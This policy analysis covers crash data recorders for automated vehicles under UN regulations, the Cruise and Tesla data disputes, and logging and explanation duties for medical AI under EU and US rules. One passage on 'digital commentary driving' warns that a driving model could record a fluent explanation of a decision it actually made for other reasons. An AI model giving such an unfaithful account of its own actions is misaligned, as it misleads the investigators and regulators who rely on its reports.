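Fleet operators choose their own monitoring charts, but regulators increasingly decide what data a car must save when it crashes. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) explains that this data is needed because, without a human driver, the automated driving system (ADS) may provide the only first-hand account of a collision.

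United Nations vehicle rules cover two recorders, the event data recorder (EDR) and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A new draft would greatly expand the DSSAD. The table compares what an investigator could learn from each recorder if the car in the earlier example braked for the pedestrian but still hit her.

| | EDR, UN Regulation 160 | DSSAD, UN Regulation 157 | DSSAD, draft UN Regulation 185 |
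|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the car move? | Who was driving? | What did the ADS detect and do? |
| Data | Speed, brakes, seat belts, airbags | Time-stamped events | Time-stamped events, motion, sensor information, images |
| Period | About five seconds before the crash | Separate moments throughout the car's use | For images, 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it |
| In the example | If triggered, that the car slowed from 50 km/h with its brakes on | That the ADS was driving and had not asked anyone to take over | Also whether the pedestrian was visible and whether the ADS detected her |

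### What an EDR stores

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets the rules for approving event data recorders (EDRs). An EDR holds measurements in a buffer and saves them when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. It saves the speed, accelerator, brake and steering readings from the few seconds before the crash, along with the change in speed during the crash and the timing of the airbags. Hitting a pedestrian slows a heavy car by much less than 8 km/h, so the EDR may save nothing unless the car has a device that fires to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet.

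Event data recorders have usually taken two readings a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between them. The UN working group on recorders has chosen ten a second for its next revision, which cuts the distance to 1.4 metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN groups' documents, manufacturers objected to the burden, while regulators argued that they need the detail to reconstruct accidents. The group plans to finish the revision in March 2027.

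A five-second recording can also be too short. The UK's Department for Transport showed the group a collision in which the car gave the driver one alert for 5 seconds, another for 8 seconds, and then a third. A five-second recording of a crash after the third alert would not include the first, so an investigator could not tell how long the driver had been ignoring the warnings. In December 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule that extends the recording period before a crash to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

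Even a longer record would not show who pressed the brake. EDRs date from a time when the answer was always the driver.

### What UN Regulation 157 adds

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car along a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else, but that person must take over when asked. The car needs a DSSAD that stores the date and time when:

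- the driver switches the system on, switches it off or overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over, and why
- the system reduces or blocks the driver's own steering or braking
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car detects a collision, or the EDR triggers
- the system begins to stop the car because nobody has taken over
- the system or the car has a serious failure

DSSAD timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time, so they show only roughly where an event happened. But when several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order. If the driver braked and the system issued a request for help in the same second, the order shows whether the driver was responding to the request or had already noticed the danger.

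The DSSAD record shows whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the system drove as it did. If the system ran into a stationary lorry without requesting that the driver take over, the record would show only that the system was active and then that there was a collision. An investigator couldn't tell whether the system had failed to detect the lorry or had detected it and failed to brake.

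### What draft UN Regulation 185 adds

Draft UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Its DSSAD rules are in Annex 8, which the working group developed from its own guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a recorder with an event log and a second, more detailed record that the car saves after a trigger such as a collision.

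| Data | Contents | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Switching a driving feature on or off | Was the ADS driving? |
| Time-stamped events | Leaving the conditions in which the feature may be used | Should it have been driving there? |
| Time-stamped events | Fallback responses, such as a stop at the roadside | What did it do when it could not continue? |
| Time series around a trigger | Vehicle dynamics | How did the car move? |
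| Time series around a trigger | Sensor information, including detected objects | What did the ADS detect? |
| Time series around a trigger | Visual images, from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | Did it miss anything? |

The draft that went to the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 had a blank where it should have specified whether the images were required. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the April correction that made them mandatory.

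Images are probably the most valuable addition, because a list of detected objects leaves out whatever the software missed. An empty list could mean that the road was clear or that the software missed a pedestrian. Images show which, at least in daylight. At night they can make a system look better than it was, as in the Tempe crash, so an investigator needs both the images and the list. A seven-second recording would have covered the Tempe crash from the first detection to the impact.

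Seven seconds of recording is less useful for rerunning the software. The AutoE2E model needs 6.4 seconds of past motion, so if the motion data covered the same seven seconds as the images, an investigator could rerun the model only for decisions in the last 0.6 seconds before the trigger.

The recorder matters more under this regulation than under an ordinary one because some of the evidence that the cars are safe will come from data collected after approval. A representative of Japan, who co-chairs the UN working group on automated driving, told the forum that the draft relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of cars in use.

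### The legal position

The regulation is not yet in force. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for it in June 2026, and according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month. But the process under the 1958 treaty behind it, through which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, takes longer.

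In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object to the regulation. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A member that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it even if it is adopted.

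The United States, China and Canada do not belong to the 1958 agreement, so the forum adopted a companion text for them, Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and a member that decides it can't must give the forum its reasons in writing. Voting for the text therefore doesn't commit the US to requiring a DSSAD.

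### Near misses and what happens after a stop

The working groups postponed several difficult questions to a second phase, including whether a near miss should trigger the recorder. The recorder group decided in March 2026 that it first needed to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety.

The European Commission has since tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Those are good scores, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a good measure produces mostly false alarms. A trigger that went off in 80% of crashes and in one of every five stretches of ordinary driving would save data almost constantly.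 The threshold would have to be much stricter, which would exclude more of the near-crashes that an investigator wants.

Another open question is what a car should record after it has stopped. The regulation uses "mitigated risk condition" for the state a car reaches when it can't continue, such as standing at the roadside. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK asks what the DSSAD has to record from then on, and whether the driving feature should switch off. If the feature switches off and recording depends on it being active, the car could move again without leaving a record.

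The rules also have a gap around remote operators. In October 2026 the UK was still proposing that the group agree on categories of remote help, such as remote assistance and remote driving, before anyone wrote new requirements. Until requirements exist, investigators trying to find out what an operator told the car will depend on whatever the company chose to log.

### Whether to record the planner

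Draft UN Regulation 185 requires data on what the ADS detected and how the car moved. It is harder to decide whether a recorder should also store what happened in the planner between detection and movement.

In a study for the UK government, the British transport research company TRL listed the data available in an automated vehicle, then asked collision investigators which items mattered most (*Preparing for UN ADS regulation*). In 2025 TRL recommended a minimum set of data that covers perception, the actions the software requested and the car's motion, but not planning.

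The attraction of such a set is that an investigator can often locate a fault by looking for two records that don't fit together:

| Records compared | Inconsistency | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Images and detected objects | A pedestrian is visible but not on the list | Perception |
| Detected objects and requested action | She is on the list, but the software didn't request braking | Prediction or planning |
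| Requested action and motion | The software requested full braking, but the car hardly slowed | Brakes, tyres or road surface |

None of these comparisons requires a manufacturer to reveal how its planner works. They also apply to planners with different designs. One company's planner may score thousands of possible paths, while another's may be part of a neural network with no separate plan to record.

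But a record can locate a fault without explaining it. Suppose a car on a motorway at 110 km/h detects a stationary lorry 180 metres ahead in its lane, but requests firm braking (6 m/s²) only when the lorry is 60 metres away. The car needs 78 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 53 km/h. The record shows that perception and the brakes worked, and that the software requested braking nearly four seconds after detecting the lorry, but it doesn't explain the delay.

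The delay could have several causes. The software may have predicted that the lorry would drive off. It may have planned to change lanes and waited for a gap that never opened. Or it may have held back in case the detection was a false alarm, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Each cause needs a different fix, and the minimum set doesn't show which one applied. The investigator would have to ask the manufacturer, which has an interest in the answer.

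Supporters of "digital commentary driving" want the car to supply more of this itself. The idea comes from advanced driver training, in which drivers describe aloud the hazards they notice and how they intend to respond. An ADS would produce a similar running account as data in a common format. In the motorway example, the entry might be "stationary lorry ahead, waiting to move right", and the investigator would know at once that the lane change was the problem.

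Recording a system's commentary is a good idea if the commentary comes directly from the numbers that set the path, as when oref0 reports the reason for an insulin dose. It is riskier for a driving model that composes its commentary in words, because the recorder could store a fluent account of a decision that the model made for other reasons.

A compromise would be to add the planned path to the minimum set, without the reasoning behind it. Almost every driving system, including end-to-end models, produces a path or the accelerations and steering from which one can be calculated. If a path has 60 points and each takes 8 bytes, storing ten paths a second for 14 seconds takes about 67 kB, a small fraction of one uncompressed camera image. In the motorway example, a path into the next lane would point to the blocked lane change, while one straight through the lorry would point to a bad forecast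 or a dismissed detection. The investigator would still have to determine which of those two had occurred, but could ask the manufacturer a narrower question.

### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

End-to-end models make the dispute more urgent, because even comparing detected objects with requested actions fails if a model has no list of objects, or has one that did not influence its path. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* shows that regulators knew of the difficulty early on. In March 2025 the European Commission submitted a proposal on recording for end-to-end systems, and Germany sent separate comments on how to record "objects". The recorder group agreed on a definition of detected objects in February 2026.

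Japan reopened the subject on 2 October 2026 with a paper for the group on automated driving. The paper credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and depending less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It also raises concerns that people can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may be unable to find the root cause. Japan proposed to identify the issues first, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then change the regulation.

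Governments and companies have since sent comments, which Japan summarised in a status update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the commenters broadly agreed that Regulation 185's existing framework can apply to end-to-end systems, that these systems should not be a special case, and that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. Japan now wants to explore explainability as a basis for finding and correcting root causes. This could lead to an amendment to the regulation or only a change to its guidance.

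These views are hard to reconcile. If end-to-end systems get no special treatment, any duty to explain has to apply to every ADS. A duty loose enough for a single neural network to meet may add little for modular systems, which can already supply more, while a strict one might rule out designs that several companies are building. The choice of duty also depends on what "explainability" means. For root-cause analysis, the most useful requirement may be a record complete enough for an investigator to rerun the decision, with and without the lorry in the images. That would also address Japan's concern about reproducibility.

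### China, the EU, the UK and the US

China's national standard GB 44497-2024 has required a DSSAD in new models with automated driving since January 2026. China is also preparing wider rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative said these rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation but have additional and more detailed provisions.

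All new cars in the EU need an EDR, and its data must be anonymous. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds approval rules, since amended, for fully automated vehicles. They require the car to record events such as collisions, failures and emergency manoeuvres, as well as its requests to a remote operator and the operator's replies. On that last point the EU is ahead of the UN group. Both the EU and the UK belong to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 would apply to them unless they opt out.

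The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on what companies tell the authorities. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than to assign blame, and it makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. The government still has to make detailed regulations to bring much of the Act into effect.

The US relies mainly on crash reports. It has no federal requirement for a DSSAD, and its EDR rules apply to recorders that manufacturers choose to fit. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA (2026) proposed in March to continue the reporting for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. In the same notice, the agency asked to extend the approval it needs to collect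 the data. By May, it was asking to reinstate that approval instead, which suggests that the approval had expired.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the possible chapters include data capture and reporting, and remote assistance. The guidance may influence what companies record, but NHTSA can't penalise them for ignoring it.

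### What Cruise showed the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The car's cameras recorded this, and Cruise staff had the video when they met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was shown the video only up to the first stop and did not receive the rest until ten days later. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, and had not mentioned the dragging. It also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from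 seeing the video clearly or in full.

The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

The data existed, so a stricter recording rule would not have prevented this. The regulators lacked their own copy. They watched a company-controlled playback over a video call and could not have known that the footage continued after the car stopped. The time-stamped events in draft Regulation 185 would help even without images. A log showing a collision, a stop and then a fallback manoeuvre would have led regulators to ask why the car had moved again with someone hurt in front of it.

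In this crash, the seven seconds of images after a trigger would include the dragging only if the car started to pull over soon enough after the first impact, or if the later movement set off its own trigger. The UK's question about recording after a stop matters in practice because the most dangerous moment for a person under the car can come after the software has classified the emergency as over.

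### The data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside it. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it while his foot was on the accelerator.

Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a file of video and Autopilot data from the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo that it did not have the file. In 2024, the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Tesla accepted that it had handled the matter badly but denied deliberately hiding the data.

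The missing file mattered because the rest of the record favoured Tesla. Speed and pedal data, which an EDR stores, showed the driver pressing the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot's cruise control from slowing the car. The plaintiffs used the Autopilot data about what the software had detected to argue that the system should have warned the driver or braked. A court that receives only part of a decision trace may therefore be misled even if every number in it is correct.

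In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Neither DSSAD regulation would have covered this car, because Autopilot assists a driver who remains responsible. The UN group's draft guidance addresses the same problem for automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a requirement that DSSAD data be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether stored in the car or on a server. If the car has manual controls, its screen must also show when the driving feature was switched on and off, with limits on who can view the times.

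An open interface would let police read a recorder without the manufacturer's help. This would have been useful in Florida, where police had the car but could not get readable Autopilot data from it. Data on a company's server is harder to obtain. A public standard can set the format of the files the company hands over, but if the company says no file exists, the investigator has nothing to connect to. The car should keep its copy until an authority confirms that it has received one. Failing that, the car could keep a list of every crash file it has sent, with the time and a hash of each, so that an investigator would know what to ask for.

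### Tesla's redacted narratives

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it collects, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in its approved conditions, and the written narrative of the crash. Tesla redacted its robotaxi crash narratives, which became public only in May 2026.

Without the narrative, a reader gets only coded fields, such as the date, the speed, the object hit and the worst injury. If an entry records that a robotaxi hit a fence at 10 km/h, the car may have misjudged a turn, another vehicle may have pushed it, or a remote operator may have been steering. The codes may not distinguish these different failures, and an outsider comparing the crash rates of two fleets would count all three in the same way.

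Companies have some reason for confidentiality, since a narrative can reveal how a system responds to a fault. That reason is weak for most of the contents, which a bystander could have observed. It is stronger for the software version, but analysts also need that to find out whether an update made crashes more frequent. NHTSA could instead publish a code that shows when the version changed without identifying it.

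Tesla's redactions kept information from the public but not from NHTSA, whereas Cruise's omission misled the regulator itself. Publishing every narrative would not have exposed that omission, because companies write the narratives themselves. NHTSA could check them against the video and event logs from a random sample of reported crashes.

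## Logging and display rules for medical AI

Vehicle rules specify what a recorder has to save and for how many seconds. The rules for medical AI are much vaguer, and they mix duties to log what the software did, disclose how it works, and let clinicians overrule it. A sepsis product could fulfil one of these duties without the others, for example by logging every score but giving nurses no way to reject an alert.

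The EU's AI Act covers recording, replaying and displaying decisions for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most medical AI. Under the Act, the maker of a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

| Article | Duty | Who has it | What it means for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Log | Maker | The software records events automatically |
| 19 | Log | Maker | The maker keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
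| 13 | Disclose | Maker | The instructions describe accuracy, limits and how to read the score |
| 14 | Let the user act | Maker | Clinicians can interpret, reject or stop the output |
| 26 | Log and oversee | Hospital | The hospital trains the people in charge, monitors the software and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Disclose | Hospital | The hospital explains a decision to the patient, but only for some systems |

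### What the log has to contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it runs in the hospital. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for medical AI, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

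It is therefore unclear whether Hospital A in the earlier example, which logged the score and the nurse's response but not the inputs, would comply. A regulator could argue that it would not, because the purpose of Article 12 is traceability and the score depends entirely on its inputs. Nobody can identify a risk such as lactate in the wrong units without the lactate values. The maker could argue that the log is enough to count alerts and dismissals, but the regulator would have the better argument. Even the biometric list omits the software version, which an investigator needs to run a decision again.

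The six-month minimum is also short. A patient who complains nine months after a missed alert may find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the log, and an analyst can't compare this winter's alerts with last winter's. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the period must also suit the system's purpose and that other laws may set a different period. The hospital's duty covers only logs under its control. If the software runs on the maker's servers, the hospital needs a contract that gives it access.

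ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard that ISO and IEC have been writing, could settle what to log. It became a Draft International Standard in 2025, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. Following a draft gives makers no legal protection, because they can presume that they comply with the Act only if they follow a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

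### What clinicians and patients have to be told

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). The detailed requirements are about the instructions for use rather than explanations of each score. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they must cover its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes explanation techniques as one way to help meet the article. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the Act ensures that users get relevant documentation but does not mandate explanation tools.

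A maker could therefore probably comply by providing a good manual. For the Epic sepsis model, the manual would have to explain how to read the score and how accuracy varies between hospitals, but it would not have to explain why a particular patient scored 31.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

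The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient whose sepsis was missed by software on a ward probably could not use this right. Annex III does include software for triaging emergency patients, so a patient whom such software put at the back of the queue could ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital might satisfy Article 86 without any feature attribution, by telling the patient that the software suggested a low priority because of a normal temperature and heart rate, and that the nurse agreed.

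EU data protection law has a separate rule for decisions made entirely by software. Abgrall and colleagues describe considerable debate about whether this rule creates a right to an explanation. In a February 2025 ruling on a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The rule will rarely help patients when a clinician makes the final decision.

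### What clinicians have to be able to do

Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

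A log cannot replace the controls that let people override a medical AI system. A dismiss button lets a nurse reject an alert, and the user of an automated insulin pump must be able to stop it and return to a safe basal rate.

Article 14 is weak because it sets no measure of effective oversight. A maker could warn about automation bias in a training slide, add a dismiss button and claim that oversight is effective. The experiments described earlier show that clinicians who can reject wrong advice often don't, but the Act does not require makers to test for this.

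### When the EU rules apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. It cites late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons compliance is harder than expected.

| System | When Articles 12 to 14, 19 and 26 apply |
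|---|---|
| Emergency triage software and other systems in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |
| Vehicles with type approval | Not directly |

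Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment under EU device law, so the relevant date for most hospitals is 2 August 2028. It is doubtful whether patients could use Article 86 before December 2027, even though the postponement does not mention it, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them don't apply until then.

The exception for existing systems could exempt a lot of software. If a private hospital buys a sepsis model in July 2028 and never changes its design, Articles 12 to 14 might never apply to it. If the maker later refits the model to the hospital's patients, as Epic does, the hospital would need to know whether that counts as a significant change in design. The amending law does not mention refitting. Refitting can change which patients set off an alert, so there is a good case for counting it, at least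 when the change is large.

The duties could also shrink before 2028. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry body's campaign for medical devices to follow a single set of rules under device law. The campaign failed, although makers of industrial AI won an exemption. But according to the text of the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law protects people at least as well. It must decide which by 2 August 2027. These articles include a maker's duties on logging, disclosure and oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the patient's right under Article 86.

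A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Makers therefore know the 2028 deadline but not exactly what they will have to do by then.

The AI Act leaves products under vehicle type approval almost entirely to vehicle law, so vehicles already have the position that the medical industry wanted. None of the articles in the first table applies to them directly. When the Commission writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components, it has to take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and oversight but not the duty to keep logs for six months. In practice, the UN recorder rules will determine what a car stores. The amending law also lets EU countries permit road tests of vehicles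 with high-risk AI, under a testing plan agreed with the authorities.

### The US test for decision support

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority over decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can see the reasons for its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, the software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The table applies them to a sepsis alert like Epic's.

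| Condition | Does the sepsis alert meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment | Probably, if it uses laboratory results and charted vital signs instead of continuous waveforms |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Yes |
| It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Arguably, although it points to a single disease |
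| The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it | Probably not |

For the last condition, the FDA expects the software or its labelling to describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm and the evidence behind it. The software should also flag missing or unusual data for the individual patient. A list of the main contributing inputs is not enough, because a nurse can't use it to judge whether all 66 inputs together justify an alert.

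The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected a list of options, because a single answer looked more like an instruction. It now does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. A rule-based program that recommends one vaccine and shows the guideline and the patient's age could benefit from this change. The new version is also less strict about risk scores.

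A sepsis alert probably counts as a medical device under FDA rules. The FDA considers that a clinician facing an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis of a recommendation, and its 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. In April 2024, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore as a medical device. The software estimates the risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs and other patient data. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years without such an authorisation.

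The exemption is reasonable for simple tools. If a program shows a published guideline and the three values that match it, a doctor can check the recommendation in seconds, and a lengthy FDA review would add little. The exemption is much riskier for complex models, because it depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians review its advice, not on whether they catch its errors. A convincing explanation could therefore help a product avoid the FDA review that would have measured its accuracy.

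### US disclosure rules

For products that remain devices, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles in 2024. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when available. They also advise makers to consider who needs this information and when those people need it in their work. The principles are not binding, and because they call for the logic only when it is available, the maker of an opaque model can still follow them.

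A federal rule on health records requires more disclosure. Since January 2025, certified health-record software has had to let users view 31 "source attributes" for each predictive model that its developer supplies. These include the model's purpose, its inputs, the uses its maker warns against, how it was tested on outside data, and the schedule for updates. The attributes describe the model in general and don't explain individual scores.

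In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, and the consultation closed in February 2026. Developers still have to provide the attributes unless a final rule removes them.

Removing these entries would be a mistake. An entry showing that no independent group had tested version 1 of the Epic model would have been a useful warning, but only to hospitals that read it before buying. A nurse deciding how to respond to an alert would rarely open it. Still, such an entry takes much less work to provide than a faithful explanation of every score.

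None of these US rules contains a general logging duty like the one in Article 12. Hospitals must have ways to record who uses systems that hold patient data, but these records are for privacy and security and need not include a model's inputs.

### A proposal for NHS safety files

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a safety file with a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how to control it, and a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard defines what evidence about a model's reasoning these documents should contain.

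*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes to fill this gap without new documents. Explanations of the model as a whole, such as Shapley values averaged over many patients, would go into the hazard log. Explanations of individual cases would support the safety case. Staff would link each explanation to the exact versions of the model and data and, after deployment, monitor whether the explanations change over time.

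Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated sepsis model. Its averaged Shapley values show that it relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer records a hazard because the model could miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers add data and retrain the model. New explanations show a better balance, and clinicians review some contrasting cases on a dashboard.

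Nobody had tried the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. The planned next step was a prototype, and Gigiu suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK scheme for testing how to regulate medical AI. The simulated example includes no accuracy figures, so it can't show that the retrained model would have missed fewer patients. A low weight for lactate may be correct if most patients have no lactate result when the model runs. Retraining a model until its explanations match what doctors expect could make it worse.

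Gigiu acknowledges that explanations can be unstable and rightly treats them as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance and bias. The proposal is less convincing when it relies on explanations to reduce automation bias, because they did little to help clinicians catch errors in experiments. Gigiu also suggests starting with lower-risk products such as triage tools, but the EU classes emergency triage software as high-risk. It would be safer to start with software that drafts clinical notes.

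### Which duties need a reason

A good log satisfies fewer of these duties than its makers might hope, but few of them strictly need a reason for each output.

| Duty | Does a log satisfy it? | Does it need a reason for the individual output? |
|---|---|---|
| Record and keep events (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Yes | No |
| Describe the system (Article 13, US source attributes) | No, it needs documentation | No |
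| Let clinicians interpret the output (Articles 13 and 14) | No | Not expressly, though one could help |
| Let clinicians reject or stop it (Article 14) | No, it needs a working control | No |
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Partly, by showing what the software and staff did | Yes, for the main elements of the decision |
| Qualify for the US exemption | Partly, by showing the inputs | Yes, for the basis of the recommendation |
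| Support a safety case (Gigiu's proposal) | Partly | Yes, for a sample of cases |

A log is more useful for the last three if it lets someone rerun the decision. Suppose a patient suspects triage software gave her a low priority because of her age. The hospital can rerun the model with a different age and check whether the priority changes. This is more reliable than a ranked list of inputs, but only for the change someone thought to test.

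### Should explanations be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory explanations argue that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing how it was made. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that Article 86 must give people enough insight to contest AI decisions effectively. BEUC focuses mainly on areas such as credit, insurance and housing, but the argument also applies to medicine. Until recently, a common formula for kidney function adjusted the result if the patient was Black, which could delay diagnosis and treatment. Doctors and patients could campaign against the adjustment because anyone could read it in the formula, whereas in an opaque model it might have gone unnoticed.

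However, some challenges do not require an explanation of the model's output. If the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples, the input values and times are enough to prove the mistake.

The other main argument for explanations is that they expose faults. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. If a hospital changed how it arranged those visits, the predictions could become wrong even though the patients were no different. They also describe models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but relied partly on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. An accuracy score could hide both of these serious faults, but researchers found them by studying the models at length. Neither case shows that a doctor would find such a fault during a shift from a list of contributing factors.

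Opponents reply that medicine already uses much that doctors can't fully explain. Abgrall and colleagues point to paracetamol, and to doctors who admit patients to intensive care partly on intuition. They also cite a survey in which the public preferred accuracy to explanations for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations in criminal justice. On this view, regulators should demand proof that a product works and leave explanations optional.

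The comparison with paracetamol is only partly convincing, because a tablet works in much the same way in every hospital, while the accuracy of the Epic model varied widely between sites. A doctor's intuition can also be wrong, but colleagues can question it, and one doctor's error doesn't affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

Evidence that a medical AI performs well can also be weaker than it looks. Abgrall and colleagues use the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery, as an example of software that works without a simple physiological explanation. Researchers at Aarhus University argued in 2022 that the way the original studies selected their data had probably exaggerated the index's accuracy. Others have found that the index closely follows the blood pressure already shown on the monitor. Examining what drove the index would have led people to ask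 sooner whether it adds anything to that reading.

The best argument against requiring a reason on every screen is that it may falsely reassure clinicians. Abgrall and colleagues warn that clinicians seem less able to correct a model's major errors when it emphasises explainability, and the experiments described earlier partly support this. They also point out that there is no standard way to check whether explanations are accurate. If the law required a reason but did not require it to reflect how the model reached its output, a maker could comply by showing whatever text sounded most plausible.

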